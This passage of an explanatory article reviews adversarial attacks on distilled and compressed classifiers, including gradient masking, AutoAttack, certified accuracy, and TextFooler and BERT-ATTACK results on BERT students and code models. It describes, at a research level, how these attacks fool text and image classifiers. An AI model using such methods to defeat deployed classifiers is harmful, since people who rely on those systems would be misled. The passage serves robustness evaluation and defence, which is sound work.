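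| | Ordinary network | Distilled at 100, run at 1 | Same student, attacker divides logits by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Gradient factor | 0.007 | $10^{-217}$ | 0.007 |
| Value in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not by itself stop them. But if the gradient for a pixel is exactly zero, it has no sign, and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

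Carlini and Wagner's networks fit this account. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the student distilled at a temperature of 100. The smoothing argument relies on the logits staying fixed, but they grew enough during training to cancel most of the temperature's effect.

The division doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the student has the same adversarial examples with or without it. It only changes the attack's ability to find them. However, the division did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

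Ordinary distillation doesn't inflate the logits in this way. Its teacher is usually trained at a temperature of 1, and distillation then softens the outputs of both networks with the same higher temperature. A student that matches such a teacher has logits of ordinary size.

### Masking without a defence

A model has gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. This was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness that changes the gradient from one run to the next, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode.

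A network can also mask its gradients unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers trained on voting data and found that two ordinary architectures produced zero gradients. These models often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Changing the attack's loss solved the problem. A very confident student could mask its gradients in the same way, whatever temperature it was trained at.

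Quantisation is a more common risk for students on devices. It saves memory by storing a network's weights, and often its activations, in a few bits each. Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so software has to substitute an approximation.

Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, quantised image classifiers to 2, 3 and 4 bits and attacked them with universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, at a budget of 10/255. On CIFAR-10, patterns made on the quantised networks caused errors on about 54% to 63% of images. Patterns made on the full-precision network, or on versions with some neurons removed after training, caused errors on 67% or more when applied to the quantised networks. The direct attack therefore missed weaknesses that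 the transfer attack found.

Quantisation had no such effect on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, so a tester can't assume that it always masks gradients. Matachana and colleagues did not test distilled students either. Their result still suggests that anyone who quantises a student before release can easily check for masking by making adversarial examples on the full-precision version and running them on the quantised one.

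### Warning signs

Several patterns in the scores reveal that an attack has failed. None of them measures how robust the student really is.

| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer attack lowers accuracy more than the direct attack at the same budget | The direct attack missed adversarial examples | Whether masking or poor attack settings caused it |
| One gradient step works better than many small steps | The many-step attack is searching badly | Whether the gradients mislead it or the step size is wrong |
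| Random search works better than PGD | PGD missed adversarial examples | Whether more steps or a different loss would find them |
| Accuracy rises when the budget grows | The attack failed at the larger budget, since it could have reused a smaller perturbation | Whether it also failed at the smaller budget |
| Accuracy stays above chance at a very large budget | The attack failed at that budget | Whether the score at the normal budget is wrong |
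| Most gradient values are exactly zero | That loss gives the attack almost no guidance | Whether the student is robust |

The very large budget in the fifth row can be 128/255, which lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. No classifier can then get more than 10% right on a balanced set with ten labels. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a version of the fourth sign, in which a stronger form of PGD did not become steadily more effective as its budget grew.

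The first sign is the most useful for testing a distilled student because the tester already has both scores. It follows from the upper-bound argument, and the tester does not have to know why the attack failed. The teacher may not be the best surrogate, however. If its adversarial examples transfer poorly to the student, examples made on a second surrogate of the student's size may expose weaknesses that the teacher's examples did not.

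A student that loses more accuracy under transfer attack than under direct attack is probably masking its gradients, but the opposite result is much weaker evidence that it is not. Suppose a student's true worst-case accuracy is 5%, its direct-attack accuracy is 60% because of masking, and its transfer-attack accuracy is 70% because the surrogate is a poor match for the student. Accuracy is lower under direct attack, as expected, but both scores greatly overstate the student's robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes an intermediate case, where accuracy is high under direct attack and fair under transfer attack, and interprets it as a mixture of masking and real robustness.

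*Fluently Lying* (2026) uses the expected order as evidence against masking. Direct attacks had an extreme effect on the object detector it tested, while transfer attacks had almost none. The effect of the direct attack also grew steadily as the search became stronger, which strengthens the case because such growth would be unlikely if the gradients carried no information. The paper left the full AutoAttack suite for future work.

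Testers have sometimes treated a standard list of five such signs as a complete test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list is incomplete for defences that add random noise inside the network, because some cases of masking don't fit it. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe the items on their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

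A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise. If the attack works about as well as before, the gradient was not helping it. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran this check on a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. The noise attack gave comparable results, so the paper attributed the defence's apparent robustness to masking.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack combines four attacks because they tend to fail on different networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

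The first part is Auto-PGD with the usual loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which may be too large to settle on a good perturbation or too small to explore. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

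The second part uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the true label's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the car picture with logits of 8, 4 and 0, the ratio is −0.5. If defensive distillation multiplied them all by 100, it would still be −0.5, whereas the gradient of the usual loss would round to zero. AutoAttack runs a targeted version of this attack against each of the nine likeliest wrong labels.

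FAB, the part that searches for the smallest perturbation, follows the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. Square Attack, the gradient-free part, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the student closer to misclassifying the image, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports the accuracy of many published defences under each attack in the ensemble. The attacks can give very different results, as they do on three CIFAR-10 models listed under the first authors Atzmon, Xiao and Pang.

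| Attack | Atzmon model | Xiao model | Pang model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 79.28% | 93.52% |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 79.67% | 39.99% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, logits ratio | 41.16% | 32.34% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 40.73% | 79.28% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 20.44% | 35.82% |
| All four combined | 40.22% | 18.50% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy originally reported | 43.17% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

On the Atzmon model, nearly all gradients of the usual loss were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. On the Xiao model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack tested. On the Pang model, a tester who ran only one attack could have overstated robust accuracy by 89 percentage points.

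AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Most of those papers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak for them, so a student's accuracy under PGD alone may also be too high.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed in advance, so it can't adjust to an unusual component in a particular model. An adaptive attack is designed for the model being tested. Its designer studies how the model works, asks why existing attacks fail on it, and changes the attack to remove the obstacle. Carlini and Wagner's division by the temperature is a simple example.

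Attacks on randomised models need a different change, because the gradient varies between runs and a single gradient can send the search in the wrong direction. For these models, the AutoAttack evaluation averaged 20 gradients at every step. It left out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make them fail. The adapted attacks lowered reported accuracy by more than 10 points in 7 of 9 cases.

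The tester should attack the complete student system as it will be deployed, including any quantisation or input processing. If a component has no useful gradient, the attack can use a smooth approximation of it to choose the perturbation. The final score must still come from the deployed system, because an example that works on the approximation may not work there.

Recent work has not removed the need for such judgement. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, describes a study which found that masking under certain training settings made TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, look more robust than it was. Another study it describes found that defences which clean images with a diffusion model had given attackers incorrect gradients. The survey concludes that no single procedure yet handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

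### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Certification approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of searching for a mistake, a program called a verifier tries to prove that none exists within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it succeeds. If $R$ is the true worst-case accuracy, then on the same inputs and at the same budget

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{certified}} \le R \le \text{Acc}_{\text{attack}}$$

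Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a student's robust accuracy, and it is too high when the attack misses adversarial examples. Gradient masking can cause such misses, but it can't raise certified accuracy, because the proof covers every permitted input, whether or not an attack could find it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so it can be too low if a proof fails on inputs where the student is robust.

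The verifier that takes the least compute uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take, computes the range of every neuron layer by layer, and ends with a range for each logit gap, which is the true label's logit minus another label's. If all of these gap ranges lie above zero, the verifier certifies the input.

Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose a pixel may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and the logit gap is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.1. The neurons always cancel, so the gap is always 0.1 and the student is always right. But interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, so it subtracts the second's highest value from the first's lowest and gets 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the proof fails.

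Stronger verifiers reduce this error by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so testers set a time limit. They count an input as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, even if no adversarial example exists.

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used such networks as teachers for students that are easier to verify. The student learns to match the teacher's internal features, while another part of its loss penalises wide interval bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their loss is

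$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term trains the student to give an adversarial image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The second is the loss under the worst logits that the interval bounds allow, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

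| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| De Palma, student | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| De Palma, teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| De Palma, student | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

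De Palma's certified figures in the table come from the first 500 test images. For the student that Melis and colleagues trained, the worst-case accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39% at the smaller budget and between 35.84% and 36.69% at the larger. No attack at those budgets can push the student's accuracy on that test set below the certified figure.

Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy of about zero for their own teachers because the verifier could not finish any of the first 10 images in the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. These low scores don't mean that an attack broke the teachers. The teachers might be more robust than their students, but nobody has proved it.

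A teacher seems to raise certified accuracy slightly. At 2/255, De Palma's students averaged 64.43% over six training runs, compared with 63.51% for the same certified training without a teacher. At 8/255, the difference was within the margin of error. Melis and colleagues beat De Palma's method by 5.40 points at 2/255 when they ran both with the same teacher and settings, but those settings came from their own method. Their gain over De Palma's published result was about half a point.

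Certified robustness also comes with lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the clean accuracy of De Palma's student was 23 points below its teacher's, which would be too large a drop for many uses. A specialised architecture trained without a teacher reached 40.39% certified accuracy at that budget, more than either distilled student. In both studies the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so neither shows that certified robustness survives distillation into a smaller network.

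## What did the two tests find for distilled text classifiers?

Guo and colleagues ran both tests on distilled text classifiers in 2021. Their teacher was a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the task, SST-2, was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They tested two students, PKD and AdaBERT. PKD is a BERT model with fewer layers and 67 million parameters, trained to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its outputs. AdaBERT is a convolutional network with 6.4 million parameters, designed by an automated search for small, accurate students.

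For the direct test, they ran TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack by Jin and colleagues, separately on each network.

| | BERT (teacher) | AdaBERT | PKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.3% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Direct-attack accuracy | 12.4% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Words changed | 19.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Queries per example | 169 | 113 | 121 |

The students were at most 3.3 points less accurate than BERT on clean sentences, but under attack they were only about half as accurate as BERT. BERT wasn't robust either, since TextFooler reversed 87% of its correct answers, compared with 92% for AdaBERT and 93% for PKD. Accuracies this close to zero don't separate networks well, so the last two rows help compare them. TextFooler stops as soon as it succeeds, and it needed about 30% fewer queries and changed fewer words on the students than on BERT.

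### Rescoring the teacher's examples

For the transfer test, Guo and colleagues gave each student the sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. AdaBERT got 53.7% of them right and PKD got 56.4%. These scores count only the sentences on which the attack had fooled BERT, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7.1% and 6.2%.

A rough conversion is possible. Suppose TextFooler skipped the sentences that BERT already got wrong, as attacks of this kind usually do. It then fooled BERT on 92.3 − 12.4 = 79.9% of all sentences. AdaBERT was right on 53.7% of those, which is 42.9% of the whole test set. The paper doesn't give AdaBERT's answers on the other 20.1%, so its accuracy over all inputs could be anywhere in this range:

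$$0.537 \times 79.9\% = 42.9\% \ \le\ \text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} \ \le\ 42.9\% + 20.1\% = 63.0\%$$

| Student | Direct-attack accuracy | Transfer accuracy, BERT fooled | Transfer accuracy, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBERT | 7.1% | 53.7% | 42.9% to 63.0% |
| PKD | 6.2% | 56.4% | 45.1% to 65.2% |

If Guo and colleagues counted BERT's clean errors as successful attacks, the ranges narrow to 47.0% to 59.4% for AdaBERT and 49.4% to 61.8% for PKD. The true figures are probably near the middle. The missing 20.1% consists of 12.4% on which the attack on BERT failed and 7.7% that BERT got wrong without any attack. The students were probably often right on the first group and often wrong on the second. If this were always so, AdaBERT would score about 55% and PKD about 57%.

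Under any of these assumptions, each student's accuracy is more than 35 points higher under the transfer attack than under the direct attack. Testing with only the transfer attack would therefore have overestimated the students' worst-case accuracy by at least that much.

The transfer attack still lowered the students' accuracy substantially. AdaBERT gets 11.0% of clean sentences wrong. Even if all of those were among the sentences on which TextFooler fooled BERT, AdaBERT would have been right on 86% of that group before the attack, so the altered wording lowered its accuracy there by at least 32 points. The same calculation gives 32 points for PKD. An attacker who changed more words than were needed to fool BERT could probably lower the students' accuracy further.

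It is less clear whether BERT's examples were effective because BERT was the teacher. Guo and colleagues also used each student as a surrogate for the other. PKD scored 61.0% on the examples that had fooled AdaBERT, and AdaBERT scored 56.5% on those that had fooled PKD. Both students scored lower on BERT's examples, PKD by 4.6 points and AdaBERT by 2.8, but each surrogate's examples covered a different group of sentences. Guo and colleagues did not test a student-sized network trained without BERT, so the transfer could come from the shared task and training data as easily as from distillation.

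Guo and colleagues also report no correlation between robustness to direct attacks and robustness to transfer attacks, but they give no figures for this. Of their two published students, AdaBERT had the higher direct-attack accuracy and the lower transfer accuracy, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern. If the observation holds more widely, researchers can't use transfer scores to rank students by their robustness to direct attacks.

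### Attempts to repair the students

Guo and colleagues tried three ways to make the student more robust. In adversarial fine-tuning, they added adversarial examples to the training data after distillation and trained the student further on the true labels alone. They also distilled AdaBERT from a BERT that had been adversarially fine-tuned, and they searched for a student architecture that resists the attack.

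| Network | Repair | Clean accuracy | Direct-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adversarial fine-tuning | 92.1% | 21.3% |
| PKD | Adversarial fine-tuning | 83.7% | 14.0% |
| AdaBERT | Adversarial fine-tuning | 73.4% | 22.0% |
| AdaBERT | Adversarial data, ordinary teacher | 87.3% | 7.6% |
| AdaBERT | Adversarially trained teacher | 87.5% | 7.3% |
| AdaBERT | Adversarially trained teacher and adversarial data | 86.5% | 7.9% |
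| New student, 24 million parameters | Architecture search | 84.1% | 45.8% |

Adversarial fine-tuning worked much better for the teacher than for the students. BERT gained 8.9 points of accuracy under attack and lost only 0.2 points on clean text. AdaBERT gained 14.9 points under attack but lost 15.6 on clean text, a poor trade-off on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The trade-off was also poor for PKD on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, where it gained 0.6 points under attack and lost 4.8 on clean text.

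Using the more robust teacher made almost no difference to the student's robustness. The teacher's accuracy under direct attack was 21.3%, but its student scored only 7.3%, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary teacher's student. When the distillation data included adversarial examples, the gap between the two students was 0.3 points. On 1,000 sentences, a score of about 7% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so differences this small could easily be noise.

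The architecture search produced by far the largest gain. It kept a population of 100 designs and repeatedly made a random change to a promising one, distilled BERT into the new design and attacked the resulting student with TextFooler. Each design's score was its clean accuracy plus its accuracy under direct attack, minus two points for every million parameters. Designs with a moderate number of attention layers tended to be more robust, although attention layers were associated with lower clean accuracy. On AG News, the search found a student with 90.3% clean accuracy and 47.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 95.0% and 27.0% for BERT.

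These last figures need checking with another attack, because the search favours designs on which TextFooler fails and the final score comes from TextFooler too. TextFooler uses the network's confidence to choose its word swaps, so a design whose confidence is a poor guide to those swaps could do well in the search without being robust. A transfer test would have been an easy check, but Guo and colleagues report none for the new students. If examples made to fool BERT had lowered the SST-2 student's accuracy over all inputs below 45.8%, that would have shown that the direct attack missed real weaknesses. Such a result is quite possible, because AdaBERT's own transfer accuracy may be as low as 43%.

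### Other tests of compressed BERT models

Other studies of compressed BERT models disagree about how much less robust to attack a student is than its teacher. Xu and colleagues also ran TextFooler on SST-2, with a six-layer student. Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT and on DistilBERT, a public six-layer student distilled from BERT, in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024).

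| Study | Student | BERT under attack | Student under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PKD | 12.4% | 6.2% | 6.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Six-layer BERT | 7.5% | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| Neshaei and colleagues | DistilBERT | 6.0% | 3.7% | 2.3 points |

The students' scores are fairly close together. Most of the variation is in BERT's score under attack, which is twice as high in one study as in another. The copies of BERT were fine-tuned separately, and the three groups may have used different TextFooler settings. The size of the gap between teacher and student may therefore depend as much on the particular teacher and attack settings as on distillation.

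The results also depended on the attack. Neshaei and colleagues ran two other word-substitution attacks on 1,000 sentences. Under PSO, which uses an evolutionary search, BERT and DistilBERT both kept 6.96% accuracy on SST-2. Under PWWS, a greedy attack, DistilBERT kept 14.2% and BERT 12.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, DistilBERT was slightly weaker under all three attacks.

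Their main subject was quantisation. Storing DistilBERT in 8 bits raised its accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 3.7% to 27.0%. But they seem to have made the adversarial examples on the original networks and then tested the quantised networks on those examples, which would make 27.0% a transfer score. Xu and colleagues attacked a quantised BERT directly and got a very similar figure, 26.5%. A direct attack should normally lower accuracy much more than a transfer attack, so TextFooler may have searched badly on the quantised network. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies used different networks. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a regularising effect of quantisation. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task from their main experiment, further training of the quantised network cut its accuracy under attack from 40.2% to 7.1%.

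Li, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *How to Select One Among All?*, mixed direct and transfer examples in a single test set. They generated the same number of TextFooler examples against each of six networks, including a BERT teacher and several of its students, and tested every network on the whole pool. For each student, one sixth of the examples therefore came from attacks on that student, one sixth from attacks on its teacher, and the rest from attacks on other small networks. Averaged over seven language tasks, the teacher scored 80.2, the four students trained with newer distillation methods scored 77.0 to 79.9, and a DistilBERT fine-tuned without further distillation scored 75.9.

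That order is plausible, but the pool was a mild test. If every example had fooled the network it came from, each network would have got at least that sixth of the pool wrong and scored no higher than 83.3%. On MNLI, all six scored between 87% and 92%, and BERT's 89.8% was higher than its clean accuracy of 84.6%. Many of the examples must therefore have failed to fool the network they came from. The pool ranks networks on altered text, but its scores are weak evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker.

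### The BERT-ATTACK comparison

Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, used BERT-base as the "attack model" against six target networks. That sounds like a transfer test with BERT-base as the surrogate. The original attack works differently, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe it in *BERT-ATTACK*:

1. It masks each word in turn and records how far the target's score for the right label falls.
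2. It asks a BERT language model which words would fit in the place of the most important ones.
3. It tries those words in the text, queries the target after each change, and stops when the target's answer changes.

BERT only generates candidate replacement words, and the attack uses the target's outputs to choose which words to replace and which candidates to keep. Rai and colleagues don't say clearly which network they used to rank the words in their version. If they followed the original method, their test is a hybrid that is much closer to a direct attack, because an attacker with only the teacher could not run it.

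| Target | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 94.4% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 92.2% | 34.4% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 90.7% | 31.4% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 88.9% | 24.6% |
| Tiny-BERT | 4.4 million | 85.1% | 11.0% |

Rai and colleagues conclude that compressed models are more vulnerable than BERT-large. But DistilBERT's teacher was BERT-base, and DistilBERT kept 12.4 points more accuracy under attack than BERT-base did. Apart from BERT-base, the smaller the target model, the lower its accuracy under attack. BERT-base may be an exception because the replacement words came from BERT-base itself and suited that target unusually well.

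The attack was also weaker than usual because it targeted only the three most important words in each film review. In the original experiments on the same dataset, BERT-ATTACK changed 4.4% of the words, about nine in an average-length review, and cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 11.4%.

### Newer tests on code models

BERT dates from 2018 and TextFooler from 2019, so the results above may not describe current students. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 use classifiers of program code, which are still fairly small encoders. Attacks on them usually rename variables, which preserves meaning more reliably than swapping synonyms because the program still does exactly the same thing.

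In *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) distilled CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, from 476 megabytes to about 3. The student matched its teacher's clean accuracy of 96% at recognising duplicated code and 98% at finding vulnerabilities. They ran four renaming attacks on each task, counting only inputs the network had classified correctly. The student was less robust than its teacher in all eight comparisons. One attack, ALERT, succeeded on 97.1% of the student's inputs in the duplication task, compared with 16.8% for a pruned CodeBERT and 9.7% for a quantised one.

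Awal and colleagues conclude that distillation is the least robust of the three methods, but the distilled network was also by far the smallest. Quantising 32-bit weights to 8 bits makes a network about four times smaller, while this student was roughly 160 times smaller than its teacher. The comparison had no 3-megabyte control trained on the labels alone, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

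*Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025) found compressed code models four times less robust than the originals to harmless edits, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms. It proposes MORPH, a distillation method that makes robustness an explicit goal. According to *Leveraging Mixture of Experts (MoE) to Improve Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a follow-up from November 2025 found that students trained with MORPH were still substantially less robust than their teachers.

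*Evasion Attacks* (2026) applies a fixed list of surface changes to ordinary-language text and measures how a DistilBERT classifier's confidence shifts. This is neither a direct nor a transfer attack, because the paper does not use any network to search for damaging changes.

### Why the students are weaker

Guo and colleagues suggest that their students were weak because a small network has less capacity, the teacher was not robust, and nobody had designed or trained the students to resist attacks.

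The evidence for capacity is the strongest. In the MNLI experiment by Xu and colleagues, the undistilled six-layer control was weaker under attack than its twelve-layer source. *Leveraging Mixture of Experts (MoE) to Improve Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* varied both the student's size and how it was taught. It trained ten experts, each on a different category of software vulnerability, instead of one general teacher. For each piece of code, a router picked the two most relevant experts, and the student learned from their combined outputs.

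| CodeBERT student | Clean accuracy | ALERT success | MHM success | WIR-Random success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, 3 MB | 54% | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| Experts, 3 MB | 62% | 51% | 68% | 65% |
| Experts, 2 MB | 60% | 57% | 72% | 69% |
| Experts, 1.6 MB | 59% | 59% | 77% | 70% |

With the same experts, all three attacks succeeded more often each time the student shrank. But at a fixed size of 3 megabytes, changing how the student was taught lowered attack success by 7 to 11 points, so size isn't the whole explanation. Part of this improvement may reflect better accuracy. Half the test programs were vulnerable, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the student with one teacher was right only 54% of the time. Small changes to a program can easily flip the answer of a network that is close to guessing. In the paper's example, the teacher was 99% confident about a program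 and its student only 51%, and renaming two variables changed the student's answer.

Guo and colleagues' own data also show that parameter count is a poor predictor of robustness. AdaBERT has about a tenth of PKD's parameters but was no weaker under direct attack.

There is less evidence that a teacher vulnerable to attack makes its student vulnerable too. When Guo and colleagues made the teacher more robust, the student's robustness hardly changed, although the teacher was still not very robust, with 21.3% accuracy under attack. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a student distilled from a fragile BERT was slightly more robust than the control.

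Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, argue that compression itself harms robustness. They tested networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that classifiers tend to get wrong if they rely on word overlap. BERT scored 59.8%, two distilled students scored 51.2% and 51.4%, and two undistilled networks of the same size scored 51.6% and 52.2%. Nearly all of the drop from BERT therefore occurs without distillation. The gap between distilled and undistilled networks was wider on a fact-checking set, up to 2.8 points, but that set has only 712 examples. Both sets are fixed, so neither measures what an attacker could find by searching for each network's own mistakes.

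The lack of a defence can explain why the students did badly, but not why they did worse than BERT, which had no defence either. The best evidence that a student's design affects its robustness comes from the architecture search, whose SST-2 student kept 33 points more accuracy under attack than BERT with less than a quarter of the parameters. That result holds only if TextFooler searched properly for adversarial examples against that student.

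## Does a robust teacher make a robust image classifier?

None of the teachers in the text experiments was robust enough to show whether robustness can pass to a student. Image classifiers allow a better test, because adversarially trained ones still classify about half of all images correctly under attack. Most studies run this test on CIFAR-10 and attack the student directly, with a budget of 8/255.

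### Distilling on clean images alone

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, began with students trained without adversarial examples. Their main student was MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, with 2.3 million parameters. They trained it to match a teacher's outputs on clean images, without using the true labels, and then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The teachers were ResNet-18 networks with 11.2 million parameters and WideResNets with 46.2 million.

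| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |

Neither the ordinary teacher nor its student had any robustness. The student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 came within about 6 percentage points of its teacher's accuracy under attack, even though it had a fifth of the parameters and was not adversarially trained itself.

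Most of the 38.21% looks like real robustness, though it was measured before AutoAttack existed and is probably a few points too high. Goldblum and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 30, which can mask gradients. But the ordinary teacher's student was trained at the same temperature and scored zero, and distilling from the robust ResNet-18 at a temperature of 1 still gave 35.44%.

The WideResNets passed on much less robustness. The adversarially trained one was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student was only 5.46% accurate under attack. On clean images, that student was 8 points more accurate than its teacher and nearly as accurate as the ordinary teacher's student. It had evidently learned to classify clean images without learning how its teacher responds to altered ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a WideResNet with 28.36% accuracy under attack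 produced a student with 1.30%.

Giving the true labels even a little weight in the loss sharply reduced the robustness that the student gained from its teacher. With 1% of the weight on the labels, the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-18's student fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5% it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. Engineers who distil for clean accuracy often give the labels far more weight, so ordinary distillation is unlikely to preserve a teacher's robustness.

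A student trained to match its teacher's outputs on clean images can still give different outputs on slightly altered copies. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised the student's accuracy under attack from 32.05% to 38.21%, because it trained the student to match the teacher on more inputs.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues then combined distillation with adversarial training in a method they call adversarially robust distillation, or ARD. Write $p(x)$ for the teacher's probabilities on an image $x$, $q(x)$ for the student's, and $D$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The loss is

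$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARD}} = (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_y^{(T)}(x)\right) + \lambda\,T^2\, D\!\left(q^{(T)}(x+\delta),\ p^{(T)}(x)\right)$$

This is the ordinary distillation loss, except that in the second term the student receives the altered image $x+\delta$ while the teacher still receives the clean one. Most of the CIFAR-10 students used $\lambda = 1$, which removes the first term. Each training step goes as follows.

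1. Take a batch of images and look up the teacher's outputs on the clean versions.
2. Run 10 steps of PGD against the student's current weights to find a $\delta$ that raises its loss on the true label.
3. Compare the student's outputs on the altered images with the teacher's outputs on the clean ones.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce the difference.

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same loop with the true label as the target. Suppose a teacher sees a clean picture of a cat and assigns a probability of 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". Adversarial training pushes the student towards 100% "cat" on the altered picture, whereas ARD pushes it towards the teacher's 70% and 20%. The softer target may be easier for a small network to reach.

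| How MobileNetV2 trained | Teacher | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on clean images | Robust ResNet-18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD | Robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD | Robust WideResNet (TRADES) | 82.63% | 50.42% |

ARD worked even with a WideResNet teacher, although a student distilled from the same WideResNet on clean images scored only 21.69%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the ARD student's score only to 49.98%. On CIFAR-100, ARD reached 27.64%, compared with 22.80% for adversarial training alone and 28.36% for the teacher.

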